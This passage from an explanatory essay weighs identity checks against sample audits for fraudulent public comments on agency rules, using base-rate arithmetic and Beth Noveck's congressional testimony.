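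A strict check does more harm when fraud is rare. Suppose a check blocks 80 percent of fakes and deters 20 percent of honest commenters. In a docket of 10,000 comments with 200 fakes, it would block 160 fakes and lose 1,960 honest comments, about 12 for each fake blocked. With 6,000 fakes, it would block 4,800 and lose 800 honest comments. The number of fakes blocked equals the number of honest comments lost when 20 percent of comments are fake. Most dockets probably have much less fraud than that, and an agency cannot know beforehand which ones are exceptions.

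Losing an honest comment may also be worse than admitting a fake. Beth Noveck, a New York University professor who had run the Obama White House's open government programme, told Congress that regulators should worry less about who signed a comment than about their failure to use good ones. In *Testimony of Beth Simone Noveck* (2020), she recommended software to remove duplicates and "sift out the real and the relevant". Such software can find relevant comments without identifying their authors, but it cannot reliably determine which are real.

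These objections apply much less to auditing a sample than to requiring identity checks for commenting. In the invented docket, the auditors contact 800 people out of 100,000, and nobody has to answer. A commenter can still leave out her name or ignore the confirmation email, and her comment counts as before. Some people might hesitate if the agency whose rule they had criticised telephoned to ask whether they meant it, so it would be better for an inspector general or GAO to make the calls.

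If an audit finds that most of the fraud came through one route, such as bulk uploads, the agency can tighten the rules for only that route. It could reasonably require an organisation that files 40,000 comments to keep proof that its supporters agreed to them, without requiring proof from a person who types a single comment into the web form.
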